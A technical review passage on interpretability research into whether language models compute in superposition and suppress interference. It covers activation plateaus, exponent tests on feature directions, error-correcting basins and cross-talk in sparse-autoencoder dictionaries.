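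The network that Gibson trained in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* also has a single layer and learned sparse codes, with a small set of neurons for each token. It has to give every active token the same output, so it must remove differences in input strength, which the ReLU task of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim preserves. Its behaviour resembles that of the hand-built filter, which removes these differences by capping each neuron, but Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of the trained weights.

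A layer with exact inputs can also learn a solution that would fail in a deeper network. *Computation in Superposition* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some of its neurons each contributed evidence for several athletes, which is superposition. Others worked in pairs that gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. The scores for a correct name add up to 0, and any other combination gives a nonzero sum, which turns on one neuron of the pair.

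Two neurons can store any number of names this way, as long as no first or last name occurs twice. But the method depends on exact cancellation. If the scores are whole numbers up to 8 and the inputs are off by 5% in opposite directions, the correct name with the highest score leaves a remainder of 0.8, while a wrong combination may leave only 1. In a two-neuron version, random changes of about 10% to the weights reduced the accuracy.

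### Networks with several layers in superposition

Few researchers have trained networks that compute in superposition over two or more layers, and no published experiment seems to show such a network learning to correct noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that until very recently no toy model had learned to compute in superposition through training, even with one layer. They leave open whether superposition survives in deeper networks and whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear there. Vaintrob also lists networks with more than two layers as future work.

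An experiment on deeper networks would need more than a suitable loss. The loss usually measures only the final output, so training pushes the middle layers to limit noise only if errors there reach the end. A network could also lower its loss by computing fewer functions or by finishing each computation within one layer, and either would leave little noise to correct. The experimenter would therefore have to check that at least two successive layers each compute more functions than they have neurons. Adding a small error to the activations between those layers would then show whether the next layer shrinks it, passes it on or amplifies it.

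## Whether language models suppress interference

Researchers can't compare a trained language model's read-offs with the correct values, as Linsefors and Bushnaq did for their rotation circuits, because nobody has a list of the features the model uses. They instead test for error correction indirectly, by adding a known disturbance to the model's activations at an early layer and measuring how much the final result changes.

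### What error correction predicts

A layer that rounds its values or keeps unused circuits silent suppresses small disturbances but not large ones. As a disturbance grows, the output should therefore stay nearly constant and then change sharply. The size at which this happens should depend on the disturbance's direction, because the suppression acts on features.

Suppose that a model with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, stores 20,000 features and that read-off errors below ⅓ don't affect its later layers. A disturbance along the direction of one inactive feature changes that feature's read-off by the disturbance's full length, so it affects the later layers when its length reaches ⅓. If it points halfway between two perpendicular feature directions, each read-off changes by 1/√2 of its length, so the length has to reach 0.47. A random direction overlaps with most features by about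 0.036 and with the closest of the 20,000 by about 0.16, so the length has to reach about 2.1. In a real rounding layer, each neuron adds up many read-offs before it rounds, which narrows the gaps between these three lengths, but their order should be the same.

A disturbance in a language model can fade without being corrected. Language models keep their activations in a residual stream, and an early disturbance stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. But the activation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer, so even an uncorrected disturbance becomes a smaller part of the whole. Tests for correction therefore need to compare disturbances from different starting points or in different directions.

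### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared the effects of changing an activation vector from different starting points in GPT-2 small. Each input was ten tokens of web text. Heimersheim changed the last token's activation vector as it entered the second of the model's twelve blocks, usually by rotating it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. He measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

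Rotating a real activation barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. Rotating an artificial vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, began to change the output immediately. Dilution in the residual stream cannot explain the difference, since it would affect both kinds of vector.

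The plateau is wide enough to matter for interference. If about 100 features are active (Heimersheim's rough figure), each with strength 1, the activation vector has a length of about 10, and rotating it by 40 degrees adds a perpendicular disturbance of length 6.4. If that disturbance is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, it adds an error of about 0.23 to each feature's read-off, compared with the error of about 0.36 that interference between the active features already causes. The comparison is rough because real features differ in strength and the random directions in the experiment were not spread evenly.

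Hänni and colleagues nevertheless called the plateaus only weak evidence of error correction. One reason for caution is that the experiment involves no feature directions. It shows that small changes to real activations have little effect in GPT-2, but not that GPT-2 suppresses them feature by feature or because of superposition. Heimersheim acknowledged that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

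Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, studied the same phenomenon as a division of activation space into stable regions. A ReLU network divides its input space into small cells, called polytopes, and computes a linear function within each one. Janiak and colleagues report that stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes and that, unlike polytopes, they correspond to differences in meaning. A plateau must therefore extend over many polytopes, and the changes from one polytope to the next must have little combined effect on the output.

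### Layer normalisation and attention

Two standard parts of a language model could produce plateaus without correcting any features. Layer normalisation rescales each activation vector before a block processes it, which removes changes in the vector's length. Attention uses softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, its weight is already close to 1, so small changes to the scores barely change the weights.

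In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and ran them through GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They gradually moved the last token's early activation from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the later activations formed plateaus, staying close to those of the first text and then switching quickly to those of the second. For others, they changed at a steady rate. Where there were plateaus, they became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement.

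To find the source of the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one component at a time, setting its output to its average over the whole path. Freezing the attention outputs hardly affected the curves, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. They also repeated the basic experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had trained further after replacing layer normalisation with a linear operation, and the curves were almost identical.

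Layer normalisation is therefore not necessary for plateaus, although it may contribute to them where present. The modified model began as an ordinary GPT-2, so it may have kept behaviour learned with normalisation. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that activation vectors get shorter near a plateau's boundary, which makes normalisation more sensitive there. But layer normalisation can mask little of the change when a vector is rotated without changing its length, as in the 40-degree experiment.

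The result for attention fits the theory, in which MLPs do the correcting, but it probably fits other explanations too. MLPs contain most of the non-linear steps that act on a single token's vector, so freezing them would probably remove plateaus whatever their cause. The evidence also comes mainly from one model and a few pairs of texts. Shinkle and Heimersheim agree that a saturated softmax could in principle produce a plateau, and conclude only that it does not cause the ones they examined.

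The softmax that turns the model's final scores into probabilities can also contribute to the plateaus by saturating, because a model that is almost certain of the next token stays almost certain after small changes. This saturation cannot fully explain the plateaus either, since they also appear in distances between activations before that softmax.

### Random directions make a poor comparison

The second prediction is that a model's output should be more sensitive to movement along feature directions than along other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving a real activation towards either another real activation, which changes a limited number of features, or a random point. The output changed at a smaller angle when the target was a real activation.

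This comparison is easy to get wrong, because a model may ignore most random directions for reasons unrelated to noise. Suppose the later layers read only 100 of 768 dimensions and are otherwise perfectly linear. A random direction then has about 36% of its length in those dimensions, so a disturbance along it must be nearly three times as large to have the same effect as one along a direction the layers use. The model would seem to suppress random disturbances although it corrects nothing. Heimersheim and Mendel knew of this problem, so they matched the covariance of their random points to that of real activations, since plain random directions had much less effect.

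Even with this matching, the baseline had a flaw, which Lee (2024) describes. Heimersheim and Mendel had obtained each direction by subtracting the original activation from the target, so a step along it also removed part of the original. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a better baseline, which mixes random directions without using the original activation. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying that baseline effects might largely explain its result on sensitive directions.

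Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction had seemed to change a model's predictions far more than a random error of the same size would. Compared with the improved baseline, the effect of the reconstruction error was no longer unusually large. Lee and Heimersheim also found that directions from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer features per input, affected the output more.

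In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues examined the starting points instead, building artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder features and perturbing them early in GPT-2. If GPT-2 used those features and its real activations were only sums of them, the artificial activations should have plateaus too. The researchers found no plateaus like those around real activations, even around artificial ones that had done well in the sensitivity test. Either the autoencoder's features are not the right ones, or real activations have structure that a sum of features misses.

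### Comparing directions with their mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids the problem with random directions by comparing two candidate feature directions with mixtures of the two. If a model uses both directions, their mixtures also lie in the part of activation space that it uses, so a weaker response to the mixtures cannot be due to their lying outside it.

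Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B. They rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 and measure how far the activations at the second-to-last layer move, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau breaks at the angle where this distance first passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' largest responses.

For each pair, they record the size of the disturbance at which the plateau breaks along the first direction alone (t₁), along the second alone (t₂), and along a range of mixtures. If x₁ and x₂ are the two components of a mixture that just breaks the plateau, they fit the exponent p in

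(x₁/t₁)ᵖ + (x₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, which becomes a circle once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity, so neither direction is special. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a rectangle. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its components crosses its threshold. After the same scaling, an equal mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single direction to break the plateau. This factor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

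Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that superposition with error correction requires p > 2. When p = 2, the model's response to a disturbance depends on a weighted sum of squares, which has at most as many independent sensitivities as there are dimensions. The response therefore cannot distinguish a much larger number of feature directions from the directions between them. For example, with three equally important directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the squared projections of a unit vector onto them add up to 3/2 whichever way it points.

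### The measured exponents

The candidate directions came from three sources. The first was a set of 33 contrastive directions, which are average activation differences between matched sets of texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They covered 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and the test used the 318 pairs that overlapped by less than 0.1. The second was MELBO, which searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The third was the 33 most active features of a sparse autoencoder.

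The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and average differences between randomly paired texts. The last control is the strictest because it differs from a contrastive direction only in that the paired texts share no concept. The final column of the table gives the extra size that an equal mixture needs to break the plateau, calculated from the median exponent.

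| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences of random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

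All three kinds of candidate have higher exponents on average than the controls, but the effect is small. A mixture of two contrastive directions has to be only about 5% larger than either direction alone, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent. The typical misfit of the curves is below 2%, so the bulge is not just a fitting error. The difference is least certain for MELBO directions, whose interval overlaps those of all three controls. These directions are also less independent evidence, because the search selects them for their large effect.

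The result for contrastive directions held in all six models tested, which have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed later layers, measured at earlier ones, added the disturbance instead of rotating, halved or doubled the threshold, or used other texts and measures of change. Mean exponents in these variations ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. They tested autoencoder features only in Gemma.

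Turning the contrastive directions gradually towards random ones lowered the exponent steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. If the contrastive directions only approximate the true features, the true features should therefore have a higher exponent.

To test this idea, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a hand-set version of Vaintrob's noise-removing network with known features. The network had 1,024 neurons and between four and sixteen times as many features. Its weights were random, and only the strength and sparsity of the connections between features and neurons and the scale of the output were tuned. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values in language models, when the test directions had an overlap of only about 0.8 with the true ones.

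In one such network, a disturbance had to reach a size of 4.1 to 4.3 along a feature, 4.7 along an equal mixture of two features, and 5.9 along a random direction, which is the predicted order. But the network's unusual activation function already flattens small inputs, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact numbers.

### What an exponent above 2 leaves open

An exponent above 2 can arise without superposition. Suppose a network has as many dimensions as features and gives each feature its own direction and threshold. Disturbances along single features then take effect at smaller sizes than mixtures do, and p is well above 2. Or suppose two features affect separate parts of a later layer, and each effect grows as the square of its disturbance. The total squared distance is then proportional to x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, which gives p = 4. So the exponent measures whether the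 model treats directions separately and responds only weakly to small disturbances along each. The 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than Gemma's dimensions, and nothing about them requires superposition.

The post version of *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* states that it cannot show directly that models compute in superposition, only that they have a property that such computation would require. It also suggests two other explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made models robust around the activations they normally produce, whether or not there is interference to correct. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and later layers may push stray points back onto it. Neither explanation accounts by itself for why named concepts should be special compared with their mixtures, but either could if the stable regions were arranged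 around concepts.

The exponent also cannot identify features on its own. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They therefore think an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a later check that applied the test to directions from the J-lens, an Anthropic interpretability method that assigns a direction to each token. The check used Qwen3.6-27B, with the disturbance added at layer 36 of 64. Across 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words, the test surprisingly did not identify the directions as privileged, although it did for contrastive directions in the same model. English words were harder to test because very few pairs of their directions were close enough to perpendicular. Ferreira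 da Silva concluded that the J-lens directions are probably not aligned with the model's features. But the J-lens had seemed reliable in other ways, so the result also lowered the authors' confidence in the test.

Some evidence suggests that the perturbations affect behaviour as well as internal distances. When Ferreira da Silva steered Qwen3 from English to Mandarin, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of about 20 degrees. The internal response peaked at about the same angle.

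### Basins around whole activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied complete activations, rather than candidate features, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They passed circles of points through several layers at a time and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring points together and where they spread them apart. A region where the layers squeeze points together, surrounded by one where they spread points apart, acts as a basin that draws disturbed activations back.

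Natural activations lie in separate basins. Along a circle through two natural activations, the layers stretch the space between them, which forms a barrier. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance also lie in regions where the layers squeeze points together, but they usually share one region, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 1.00, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. This qualifies the 2024 finding that only natural activations seemed to have any flat surroundings.

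Artificial activations also get shorter in many layers, while natural ones get moderately longer from layer to layer. The residual stream adds each layer's output to what is already there, so a vector can shrink only if the layer writes something partly opposed to it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations begin to lengthen at the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers gradually move the artificial activations to regions where natural activations lie.

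Some basins correspond to recognisable properties, such as language. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text occupy three neighbouring basins, and the English basin is the largest. Finlayson and colleagues used this to improve steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They chose the vector's strength separately for each token so that the activation was at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On new web text, the rate of non-Chinese output was 6.6% with this method and 8.2% with the best fixed strength.

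These results strengthen the case that models correct disturbances, but they are weaker evidence about interference. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the layers move activations towards regions that produce coherent text, which would be useful even in a network without superposition. A basin for Chinese text is also much broader than the flat zone of a single feature in the theory. Showing that crossing a barrier consists of many small features passing their thresholds could connect the basins to the flat zones, but the experiments do not examine individual features at that scale.

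### Self-repair is a different effect

Finlayson and colleagues also cite research on self-repair as earlier evidence of error correction. In those experiments, when researchers remove a component such as an attention head, later components change their output to make up for part of the loss, so the model's answer changes less than the removed component's contribution would suggest.

Self-repair and noise suppression can produce the same flat response, but they work differently. A rounding layer returns a value to the nearest allowed one, whatever disturbed it. If a researcher deletes the component that computes a feature, the feature's read-off falls from 1 to about 0, and a rounding layer will keep it at 0. Restoring the feature takes another component that can supply the same information, so self-repair is evidence of redundancy or backup, which a network could have even without interference.

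A third kind of correction takes place between neighbouring layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that in five of seven major families of open models, a layer counteracts part of what the preceding layer wrote. The effect is strongest on punctuation and numbers, and it is limited to a small part of the activation space, while the layer reinforces other parts. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. This would be selection among meaningful features, whereas interference is a by-product of shared neurons. But it could also make an early disturbance fade, and a perturbation experiment that measures only the final output cannot distinguish it from noise suppression.

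### How much cross-talk released dictionaries have

How much correction a model needs depends on how much its features overlap. The closest available measurements come from sparse autoencoders, which learn lists of candidate feature directions called dictionaries. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices, 24 of them dictionaries, and all 40 had more cross-talk than random codes of the same shape.

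Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned and is not a side effect of fitting an autoencoder. They compared two sets of dictionaries for the same ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. One set came from the trained model and the other from a copy with random weights, and both were trained with the same recipe. In the copy, the mean squared cross-talk was only 0.4% to 0.65% above the lower bound, and the trained model's dictionary had more in every layer. This is the only such matched pair they know of.

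The excess varied more with depth than with dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B it was 20% at layer 17 and 1.8% at the last layer, although other models showed different patterns. In one layer of Pythia-160m, it stayed at about 7% as the dictionary grew from 5 to 85 times the layer's width.

Cross-talk is also uneven because some features have much less leverage, or share of the layer's capacity, than others. A feature with half the average leverage has about twice the average squared cross-talk. Once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix, at least one feature is certain to become undetectable by any weighted sum and cut-off. This limit is 4 to 40 features lower than for a random code of the same shape. It describes the worst case, and text may never produce the combinations of features that cause it.

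If the dictionaries did list the model's features, the model would need somewhat more error correction than the theory's random codes suggest, but most of that need would exist with random codes too. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, 50 of them on with equal strength, random directions give a typical read-off error of 0.11. The worst error on a given input is about 0.52, which is enough to confuse on with off. Raising the squared cross-talk by 20% increases the worst error to about 0.57. A model that needed all these features as clean on/off values would therefore have to correct errors with or without the extra cross-talk.

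### Why a dictionary may not list the model's features

The condition in that argument is doubtful. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time, and this objective does not depend on which directions the next layer reads. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the data, rather than features of the model, which its own computations use. Heimersheim similarly worried in 2024 that an autoencoder might include a concept because it is common in the training text, not because the model uses it.

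Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. The excess in Pythia's dictionaries hardly changed between sizes of 5 and 85 times the width, so it cannot indicate how many features the model has. Some entries may never become active on real text. These entries don't affect what the autoencoder computes, but their directions still change the leverage of all the others, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different scores.

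A dictionary may also leave features out. In the discussion of *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a participant described restoring only the part of an activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This raised the model's score for a different verb, as if the leftover contained information specific to the text. The participants had not ruled out that the score rose because the unusual activations disrupted later layers.

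The perturbation experiments give mixed evidence on whether models privilege dictionary directions. In GPT-2, activations assembled from autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that real activations have, but in Gemma, autoencoder features had exponents above 2. The Gemma test covered only the 33 most active of about 16,000 features in the dictionary, so it does not show how the rarer features behave. Those make up nearly all of the dictionary and therefore nearly all of the pairs in the cross-talk average.
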